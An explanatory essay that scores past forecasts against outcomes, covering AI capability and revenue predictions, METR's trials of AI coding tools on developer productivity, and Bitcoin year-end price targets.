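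The expert panel did better, though its question was easier because substantial help from AI was enough. The median expert gave that a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Since it has now happened, the squared errors are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. The most confident quarter of experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, for a squared error of at most 0.25. For 2040, Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. So some of the panel expected the result, but their views had little effect on the median.

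The difference in wording matters for the Riemann hypothesis. According to VentureBeat, human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for the recent results. Results produced this way clearly count under the panel's rule. Someone who reads the researchers' survey as requiring AI to work alone might doubt that this one proof counts, but the gap to 2054 is too large for the wording to explain.

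Enthusiasts also failed to foresee the progress in mathematics. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. That was a plausible reason to doubt that benchmark scores would carry over to research, but it turned out to be wrong in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who predicted the progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

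### Company leaders and AI 2027

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were almost the only group to overestimate AI progress, and they did so only slightly. His rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to eighteen months.

These leaders have been good at predicting whether a capability will arrive but poor at predicting when. Under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues applied to older technology forecasts, a forecast that something will happen in six months is correct only if it happens after about four to eight months, so the forecast would fail if the event took a year. Listening to these leaders could still help a company decide whether to prepare for a new capability, but a company that had signed a contract assuming the capability would arrive in six months could lose a lot of money.

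AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favourable. As of September 2026, it had settled five well-known claims and marked one as a hit, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's forecast about AI-written code. But the ledger is meant to collect the "loudest" predictions, and five such predictions can't show how often company leaders are right.

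Whether Altman's forecast was right also depends on what counts as joining the workforce. General-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025, but coding agents did not. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its coding agent was generating revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

Some of the leaders' boldest forecasts are still open. Anthropic has said that "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly by 2030, AI systems will resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase quoted in *The case for AGI by 2030*. The word "possibly" makes the forecast for the earlier dates impossible to score. The 2030 deadline is clearer, provided that people can agree by then on what would count. Todd's rule can't tell us in advance whether the forecast is right, because he derived the rule from forecasts that had largely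 come true, and it doesn't show which of the remaining ones will.

The most detailed enthusiastic forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which describes how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later, as can happen when the possible dates stretch far into the future. The scenario also includes many smaller predictions along the way, which several of the forecasters have been grading.

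*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares how far each quantity has moved with how far it had moved by the same date in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 50% means that reality is moving half as fast as the scenario. The overall pace was about 65%, averaged over categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the forecasters did not want it to dominate the result.

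*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. The new estimate leaves out the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, so the increase may partly reflect the change of questions. At a pace of 65%, progress that the scenario expected in a year would take about 18 months. Passing Fye's 30% rule requires a pace of at least 77%. The first overall grade fails this test, and the later range includes values both above and below 77%.

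The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Its leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion. Its forecasters call their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, because the opinion survey they chose to measure it showed no increase. They wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated public concern. The scenario's forecasters also wrongly expected China to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and the race between American companies is closer than they predicted.

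In November 2026 the same group sharply revised its view. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%.

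That is a striking miss by forecasters known for expecting fast progress, but it is based on a much less certain estimate than a benchmark score. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025. They now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, so most of the predictions that made the scenario famous have yet to be tested.

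Two other records illustrate how a grader's choices affect the result. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes predictions for the following twelve months and has graded 69 of them since 2018. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, which is a score of 48% if partly right predictions get no credit and 57% if they get half. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong (that freely available models would fade) and four as open or too recent to judge. "On track" is a weaker verdict than "correct", so this record can't be compared directly with the 48%.

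### The economy, and the choice of questions

The slower forecasts held up for the economy as a whole. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says it hasn't had one. He had also written in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as usual for a while.

This fits with the surge in revenue. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic's $100 billion would equal about a third of 1% of that even if it all came from American customers. Revenue doesn't measure the value customers get, and productivity gains could be larger, but AI companies can grow several times over before anyone sees a clear change in national output.

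Because enthusiasts and sceptics made the same forecast, its success doesn't favour either side. It was also close to a forecast of no change over a year or two, which is usually safe for national output. The two sides disagree about later years. One forecast that could eventually help to settle the disagreement concerns the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies who have no more than a year's experience. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023, and about 7% when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in late 2025. The median expert expects it to stay close to 7% through 2040. Some panel members attribute the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, so its persistence would not by itself show which explanation was right.

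The forecasting record depends heavily on who chose the questions. Epoch AI says that the AI Digest survey helps track the worldview behind the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI speeds up AI research and great dangers follow. About half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to that research. AI developers work to raise scores on such tests, and a score of 2% on a new benchmark has far more room to rise than to fall. Lower forecasts might have been more accurate in a survey about wages or how reliably AI handles ordinary office work.

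However, the survey's organisers did not just pick questions that enthusiasts would get right. Respondents forecast public concern badly, and their biggest surprise on revenue was that they had been too cautious. The choice of questions can explain why so much of the evidence concerns fast-changing quantities, but not why people who knew these quantities were changing fast still underestimated most of them.

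A survey's answer options can also favour enthusiasts or sceptics. The expert panel considered three scenarios for 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. According to the launch announcement, quoted in a comment below *Introducing LEAP*, AI in the slow scenario is a useful assistant but does not transform society. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even this scenario assumes a lot of progress. It cites a Morgan Stanley analyst, known for optimism about robots, who expects a general-purpose household robot to take until about 2035, later than the slow scenario seems to require. If the slow scenario is already ambitious, sceptics who expect less have no accurate answer to choose, and the survey will make them look more enthusiastic than they are.

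The people who score forecasts also choose which ones to include. Todd looked for forecasts about capabilities, adoption and revenue over an 18-month period in which all three rose quickly, while the ledger collected famous claims that were likely to be exaggerated. Both selections are defensible, but they would give readers opposite impressions of the same period.

Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 are fairer to both enthusiasts and sceptics. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she listed five things that AI could not yet do but probably would be able to do by then, and five in the same subjects that it probably still would not. She expected AI to be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests but not a wedding for 100, and to make a coherent four-minute video but not a short film good enough for a festival. She was about 80% confident in each prediction, so she expected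 roughly one mistake in each list. She also predicted that AI would still be unable to write a mathematics paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could accept. Given the results of autumn 2026, that prediction is probably one of the mistakes.

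## Expected and measured gains from AI coding tools

Forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue for 2025 and 2026 were mostly too low, but in early 2025 people expected too much of AI coding tools. This case is unusually informative because some of the forecasters were using the tools themselves, and researchers then timed their work. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) report in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* that by 2025, 84% of professional developers had adopted AI coding assistants or wanted to.

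### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on large projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task.

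When AI was allowed, the developers could choose any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and recorded how long each took, including the time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. The researchers measured time because counts of output can mislead. AI may write more lines of code to do the same job, and a developer can split one piece of work into several.

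| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time taken | A task that takes two hours without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast (34 people) | 39% less | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast (54 people) | 38% less | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 96 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 143 minutes |

The confidence interval for the slowdown (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. The forecasts were still clearly too optimistic, because even a 2% slowdown would be 26 percentage points away from what the developers forecast.

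A forecast of no effect would have been more accurate than any group's forecast. It would have missed the measured result by 19 points, compared with 43 for the developers' forecast and 58 for the economists'. It would also have been sceptical by these groups' standards, yet still too optimistic. The economists and machine-learning experts had detailed information about the study and an incentive to think carefully, since they could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer.

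### Why the developers misjudged the effect

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they never saw directly because they did each task only once. A developer who finishes a task in 143 minutes with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without AI. If the guess is three hours, AI seems to have saved 37 minutes.

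Each developer did about 15 tasks, which ranged from minutes to hours of work. A 19% difference is hard to spot among so few tasks of such varied length, so even developers who had written down every time could have come away with the wrong impression after comparing their tasks.

In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and sitting idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and all said they had to modify AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away and writing the code himself.

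The slowdown is odd because using AI was optional. Developers who realised it was slowing them down could have stopped using it, which would have kept the average effect near zero. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the likely causes, because it may have led developers to use AI on tasks they would have finished sooner alone. Some may have knowingly worked more slowly because using AI was easier, but that wouldn't explain why they thought they had been faster.

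Developers may also have taken longer because they did more. When using AI, they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, though the difference was not statistically significant. But AI caused a smaller slowdown among developers who said it had led them to expand their tasks, whereas this explanation predicts a larger one.

### The limits of the 2025 result

The trial covered an unusual kind of work, on projects that were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code and many unwritten conventions. The developers knew these conventions, but the AI lacked this knowledge, and one developer compared it to a new contributor. There was moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best, while several found it very helpful for tasks they had never done before.

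The tasks were also short, because METR asked developers to break up any that would take more than two hours. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount.

Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code, and they do not claim that AI slowed down most developers. In one earlier experiment they cite, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI. That task was small and self-contained, and probably resembled many examples in the AI's training data. Both results can be right, but neither measures the effect of AI across a whole company.

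### METR's follow-up and other recent studies

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time more developers were using coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the results are unreliable. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

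The true gains were probably larger, because developers kept the tasks AI was best at out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on eight of ten equally long tasks and 80% on the other two. It saves 20% overall, but a trial without the other two would measure a saving of 5%.

Some developers refused to take part, partly because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much. The refusals show that developers expected AI to help, but the developers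 in the first trial had expected that too, so the refusals do not settle the matter.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants could not choose their tasks. Everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same AI training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone used AI, the pilot measures the gain from a better model, not the gain over working without AI.

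Outsiders will find it hard to judge METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. They estimate that engineers who adopted agents completed about 24% more pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review) than they would have otherwise. The increase lasted throughout the four months studied, so early enthusiasm alone doesn't explain it. The estimate excludes any gains from the older AI tools these engineers already had. Because the engineers chose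 whether to adopt the agents, the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. The field experiments they review range from no significant change in pull requests to a significant increase.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of coding tasks that firms finished and put into use did not rise significantly. The data rule out an increase in finished tasks of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer, and more code needed revision.

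Demirer, Musolff and Yang found larger gains, but these also shrank as the work approached release. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Releases to popular app stores rose without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore both cite the study by choosing different measures, such as coding activity or downloads.

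### What users report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

The gain in speed from AI can differ from the gain in value because people take on different work when AI makes some tasks quicker. Suppose a developer spends seven hours of an eight-hour day on ordinary work and one hour using AI to build a chart of the project's data. The chart would have taken ten hours by hand, so the developer has done 17 hours' work in eight, more than doubling their speed. But if the chart is worth only as much as two hours of ordinary work, the value of the day's work has risen by about 13%. METR (2026) expects estimates based on time savings to be inflated because people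 shift towards the tasks where AI saves the most time.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from only two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also over-represent people with strong views about AI.

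The wider literature shows a similar gap. Wittig and colleagues found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using about five. Positive results were more common when researchers asked developers for their impressions than when they used objective measures or statistical tests. Users' preferences may also not reflect all of a tool's effects. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents helped people complete their initial tasks correctly but left them understanding the code less well, and people still preferred using the agents.

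### Amodei's forecast about AI-written code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to decide what to build, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

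Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean "all the code produced", which is the natural reading. For the first forecast to be right in that sense, AI had to be writing 90% of all code by 10 September 2025, and the available figures are far lower. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the share at 20–30% for some projects in April 2025. A short blog post, *METR Redesigns AI Productivity Study* (2026), gives 22% of production code for late 2025 and 26.9% for early 2026. The blog post is a weak source, but the true share would have to be several times higher than its figures for the forecast to have been right.

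The forecast that AI may be writing "essentially all" code within twelve months looks more accurate for some companies. Google reported in 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from just over a quarter in late 2024. "Essentially all" was therefore about 25 percentage points too high for Google, while a forecast of no change would have been about 50 points too low. However, Google's figure is self-reported, and leading AI developers are likely to adopt their own tools sooner than other firms. For code in general, the forecast can't be scored because it was worded as something that "may" happen.

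In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI had improved about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin is reasonable for a long-term trend, but it is two to four times the length of a six-month forecast.

Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would not show how much faster developers had become. Suppose writing code takes a third of a developer's week, and AI takes over all of it without creating extra work. The developer then finishes the same work in two-thirds of the time, which is 1.5 times as fast. But if checking the AI's code takes as long as writing it used to, the developer saves no time, even though AI writes all the code.

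### The 95% failure claim

In August 2025, news outlets reported an MIT finding that 95% of companies were getting nothing from generative AI. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. It covers corporate AI in general, so it is much broader than the coding trials. Its summary refers to 95% of organisations getting "zero return", but in a passage quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), the successful 5% are pilot projects that companies had integrated into their work. These are different quantities. A company with one successful pilot out of ten has a 90% failure rate but is getting a return.

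The successful pilots were "extracting millions in value", while the vast majority had no measurable effect on profit and loss. These two descriptions leave out projects with smaller gains, such as one that saved $200,000. Time saved also doesn't automatically appear in a company's accounts. If AI saves each of 20 developers two hours a week and they spend the time on other work, the company's costs stay the same, and its revenue rises only if that work leads to more sales.

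The evidence was also thin for such a precise figure. According to PPC Land, the researchers examined more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three. Even if the 52 had been a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%.

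The report does support the more modest claim that most corporate AI projects had not produced a measurable profit by mid-2025. That fits the rise in abandoned pilots that The Economist reported the same year. But it isn't evidence that employees found AI useless. Fortune (2025) notes that the 95% figure concerns formal investments, while workers at more than 90% of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs. Those workers may have overestimated the benefits, as the developers in METR's study did, but a profit-and-loss statement doesn't show whether they did.

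### How quickly the evidence aged

Looking back after a year of growing use, the median respondent to METR's 2026 survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found that AI slowed developers down. The survey mostly covered different people doing different work, so some respondents may well have been right.

The trial's result has also lasted longer than it should have. In METR's follow-up, the estimate for the returning developers changed from 19% more time with AI tools to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding*, which appeared in August 2026, describes it as essentially unchanged. METR had called the new result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as another slowdown.

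A developer who believed throughout 2025 that AI cut task times by 20% would have been badly wrong in the spring but, on METR's uncertain estimate, about right by the end of the year. The belief would have become more accurate because the tools improved, even if the developer was no better at judging them. A manager who in 2026 still relied on the 19% slowdown would probably have had a less accurate estimate than the developer by then, despite starting with much better evidence.

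## Bitcoin price forecasts

Forecasts of Bitcoin's price are easier to score than forecasts about coding tools, because nobody disputes what the price was. Bitcoin, a digital currency that began in 2009, pays no interest and earns no profits, so most people who buy it hope to sell it for more. Investors and analysts regularly publish year-end price targets, which include the number and deadline that many technology forecasts lack.

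### Targets for 2025 and 2024

Bitcoin started 2025 at roughly $95,000, reached a record of $126,080 in October and ended the year at about $88,000. DL News' *Just how bad were 2025 Bitcoin price predictions* (2025) follows three prominent enthusiasts through the year: Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat, Arthur Hayes, who co-founded the crypto exchange BitMEX, and Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy owns more Bitcoin than any other.

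| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Price | Forecast divided by closing price |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, January | $250,000 | 2.8 |
| Hayes, first half of the year | $200,000 or more | At least 2.3 |
| Lee, September | $200,000 | 2.3 |
| Saylor, 29 October | $150,000 | 1.7 |
| Hayes, late November | $200,000 | 2.3 |
| Lee, late November | Above $100,000 | At least 1.1 |
| No change from the opening price | $95,000 | 1.1 |

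Apart from Lee's last target, every price these three men forecast was above the October record, so those forecasts would have been wrong on any day of the year. When Hayes repeated his $200,000 forecast in late November, the price had to more than double in about a month to reach it.

Two less famous forecasts for 2025 came true. In DL News' *How Bitcoin predictions from Cathie Wood, Mike Novogratz, and Michael Saylor* (2024), the analyst Noelle Acheson expected the price to pass $125,000, which it did by about $1,000, and the investment firm VanEck expected new highs. Both forecasts were easier to meet than Lee's because Bitcoin only had to reach the price at some point, not end the year there. If a price is as likely to rise as to fall from any level, then half the times it reaches $125,000 it will end the year below that, so reaching the level is about twice as likely as finishing above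 it.

The record for 2024 is better. Bitcoin began that year at about $42,000, passed $106,000 in December and finished at roughly $95,000.

| Forecast for the end of 2024 | Price | Forecast divided by closing price |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes, October 2023 | $70,000 | 0.7 |
| Bitwise (investment firm), late 2023 | Above $80,000 | Correct |
| Mike Novogratz (investor), March 2024 | $100,000 | 1.1 |
| Tim Draper (investor), November 2024 | $120,000 | 1.3 |
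| Matrixport (crypto firm), July 2023 | $125,000 | 1.3 |
| Standard Chartered (bank), final target | $125,000 | 1.3 |
| Draper, April 2024 | $250,000 | 2.6 |
| No change from the opening price | $42,000 | 0.4 |

A forecast of no change would have been less accurate than every forecast here except Draper's in April. Someone who dismissed $100,000 as hype would have been much further off than the people predicting it. DL News reported that the $120,000 and $125,000 targets were about $20,000 too high, but it published before the year ended, and by the end of December the gap had grown to between $25,000 and $30,000.

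Some of these forecasters had already been badly wrong. In 2021 Novogratz had predicted $500,000 for 2024. Draper had said in 2018, and again in June 2021, that Bitcoin would reach $250,000 in 2022. It ended that year just above $16,500 (Daniel, 2023, *The 'everything bubble' has popped*), so his target was 15 times too high. Draper then moved the date to mid-2023, to the end of 2023 and to the end of 2024. A forecast of no change for 2022 would also have been three times too high, because Bitcoin began the year just under $50,000.

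### The Finder panel and the banks in 2026

A panel that answers the same questions at the same time gives a fairer sample of forecasts than journalists' reviews of old predictions, which tend to feature famous people and extreme numbers. Between late December 2025 and January 2026, the comparison website Finder surveyed 21 crypto specialists for *Bitcoin (BTC) Price Prediction 2026, 2030 & 2035* (2026). On average, they expected Bitcoin to end 2026 at $133,688, with individual forecasts ranging from $66,000 to $286,000.

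| Quantity for 2026 | Panel's average | Most pessimistic forecast | Actual, up to 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price at the end of the year | $133,688 | $66,000 | $46,277 (latest price) |
| Lowest price | $73,324 | $50,000 | $41,399 |

The latest price comes from Daodu (2026), in *Standard Chartered Halved Its Bitcoin Price Target*, and the low from Lacsina, in *Bitcoin plunges towards $40,000 as crypto borrowers face mounting pressure*. With less than four weeks of the year left, the panel's average forecast was 2.9 times the market price, and even its most pessimistic member's forecast was 43% above that price. The price had also fallen below the lowest level any panellist expected it to touch.

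A few very high forecasts raised the average, but not enough to explain the error. The average would still have been about $114,000 without the three highest forecasts that Finder attributes to named panellists ($286,000, $251,000 and $220,000).

The panel could reasonably object that nobody could have foreseen Bitcoin's plunge in December. It began on 3 December, after technology companies and government agencies warned that encryption needed to improve. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026), investors feared that advances in AI and quantum computing could break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin, which would let a thief work out the private keys that control people's coins.

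But the forecast was already far too high before the plunge. On 2 December the price was $59,818 (Hostetler, 2026, *Current price of Bitcoin for December 2, 2026*), so about 85% of the gap between the panel's average and the 6 December price existed by then. More than half of the gap existed on 6 October, when Bitcoin was at $85,896.

Banks and brokers revised their targets during the year. Daodu (2026), in *Citi, Standard Chartered and Bernstein All Cut Their Bitcoin Targets in 2026*, reports that Citi first set a target of $143,000, cut it to $112,000 and then to $82,000 by July, and later raised it to $113,000. The July target was Citi's most accurate, within 5% of the October price. The broker Bernstein still had a target of $125,000 in October.

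Standard Chartered cut its 2026 Bitcoin target from $150,000 to $100,000 in February. At the start of December, the bank suggested that Bitcoin was close to its lowest point. Three days later, with the price near $50,000, it cut the target again to $60,000. It also halved its 2030 forecast from $500,000 to $250,000. Judged only on its final 2026 target, Standard Chartered would look fairly accurate, but it set that target 27 days before the deadline. A fair comparison of forecasters would use forecasts made on the same date.

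### Forecasts of collapse

In December 2013 Mark T. Williams, who taught finance at Boston University, predicted in Business Insider that Bitcoin would trade below $10 by the middle of 2014. He was right that the price would fall, and Bitcoin lost more than half its value over 2014. But in the middle of that year it still traded above $600, about 60 times the level he had predicted.

Percentages understate the error in a forecast that is too low, because a price forecast can't be more than 100% too low but can be too high by any amount. Williams's forecast was 98% too low, while Draper's for 2022 was about 1,400% too high. Dividing the larger of the forecast and the actual price by the smaller treats both kinds of error equally, and on that measure Williams missed by about four times as much as Draper.

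Other sceptics don't give a date. John Hawkins of the University of Canberra, whom Finder calls its "resident crypto skeptic", said in the survey that Bitcoin was a speculative bubble and that President Trump's support would not keep prices up for long. The fall in 2026 fits that view, but a fall in 2030 would fit it equally well because he didn't say when prices would drop. Even after the December plunge, Bitcoin was worth about 70 times as much as in mid-2014, so people who stayed away because they expected an early collapse missed a very large gain.

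Alexander Kuptsikevich, an analyst at the broker FxPro, gave the most accurate year-end forecast for 2026 in the Finder survey, at $66,000. He was more sceptical than the rest of the panel but still overestimated the price. He based his forecast on distrust caused by weak and fraudulent smaller tokens rather than on a threat to encryption, so he deserves more credit for the direction than for the reason.

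### The naive baseline for a price

The usual naive baseline for a price forecast is today's price. If Bitcoin costs $80,000 today, the naive forecast for any later date is $80,000, which implies a return of zero for an investor. This forecast is hard to beat because traders have usually already acted on what they know.

*Bitcoin Price Prediction* (Baquero, 2026) reviewed the research and discussed 23 papers in detail. It found no peer-reviewed study in which a model reliably beat the naive baseline one to six months ahead across different market conditions. Testing across different conditions matters because a model that always predicts a rise will look accurate if researchers test it only on a year when the price rose.

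Baquero reviews a study that tested 12 models on cryptocurrency prices, giving each model only data from before the period it was forecasting. Naive rules consistently did better than the complex models at horizons of 1, 7 and 30 days. For horizons of several months, the main evidence is a study that Baquero co-wrote, which had not yet passed peer review. It divided 2016 to 2026 into five separate test periods and tested 40 models that could adjust the current price up or down. In every period, the best adjustment according to the earlier data was zero. Other researchers have not yet repeated that test, and neither study covers the one-year horizon of most published price targets.

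Some models beat the baseline at daily intervals but not at hourly ones, and their advantage may be too small to cover the cost of trading. In one study that Baquero cites, the best predictor was right about the direction of the price around 57% of the time, and most were close to 50%.

Sellers of prediction software advertise accuracy of 95 to 99%. Such a figure can be true even if the software is useless. If the price typically moves 3% in a day, a program that gives today's price as its forecast for tomorrow will typically be off by about 3%, which the seller can describe as 97% accuracy.

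The stock-to-flow model, one of two popular models that forecast Bitcoin's price over several years, values Bitcoin by its scarcity, measured as the number of existing coins divided by the number that miners add each year. It fits past prices well but, according to research that Baquero reviews, has little or no ability to predict new ones. Scarcity and price both rose over time, and that shared trend does not show that scarcity drove the price. When the model's price forecasts failed, its creator began to talk about averages over four-year periods and then about Bitcoin's "value" as distinct from its price. Nobody can observe that value, so no price could now prove the model wrong.

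The other model is a power law, in which the price grows in proportion to Bitcoin's age raised to the power of 5.69. The price should therefore rise about fifty-fold each time Bitcoin's age doubles. The curve fits past prices closely, and Baquero considers it the best candidate to beat the naive baseline over several years, though it still lacks important statistical tests. It is much less helpful over a single year. For a 17-year-old Bitcoin, it implies growth of about 38% in the next year, but the price fell 34% in the year to 2 December 2026.

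### Experts who were right for a few days

Gerritsen, Lugtigheid and Walther (2021), in *Can Bitcoin Investors Profit from Predictions by Crypto Experts?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about human forecasters. They collected 222 predictions that 119 experts published between January 2012 and March 2020. Of these, 153 were for a rise, 45 for a fall and 24 for little change. The three researchers read each prediction independently and left out any whose direction they disagreed about.

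They then ran an event study, which measures whether a price behaves unusually around an event, in this case the publication of a prediction. They calculated Bitcoin's average daily return over a period ending six days before publication. They subtracted that average from the return on the day of publication and on each of the next four days, and added up the differences, called abnormal returns. If Bitcoin had been gaining an average of 0.3% a day and fell by 1% on the day of a prediction, the abnormal return for that day would be −1.3%.

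| Prediction | Number | Abnormal return over five days |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | 153 | −1.1% (not statistically significant) |
| Little change | 24 | −5.5% |
| Fall | 45 | −7.0% |

Gerritsen and colleagues conclude that the experts were skilled and that their predictions helped the market find the right price. Prices had not moved unusually in the four days before the predictions, so the experts were not just describing falls that had already begun. But the experts may have caused some of the falls, because investors who read a gloomy prediction may sell. A fall caused only by worried readers might reverse a week later, but the study stops after four days. The effect is also less certain when the day of publication is excluded, because one of the statistical tests then gives no significant result.

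Even if the experts were skilled, that would not make year-end targets accurate. The study checks whether the price rose or fell over five days, not whether it reached a particular number. When an expert gave both short-term and long-term predictions, the researchers used only the short-term one. A 7% fall is also small compared with the errors in year-end targets, since several targets were more than double the closing price.

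The useful predictions were less common. More than two-thirds of the experts' predictions were for a rise, and no unusual gain followed them. Nearly all the year-end targets for 2024 and 2025 were also for a rise.

### Forecasters who own Bitcoin

Gerritsen and colleagues suggest that investors may ignore predictions that Bitcoin's price will rise because they suspect that the forecasters own Bitcoin. Predictions of a fall are more believable because few experts could profit from making them. Betting against Bitcoin was impossible until December 2017 and expensive afterwards.

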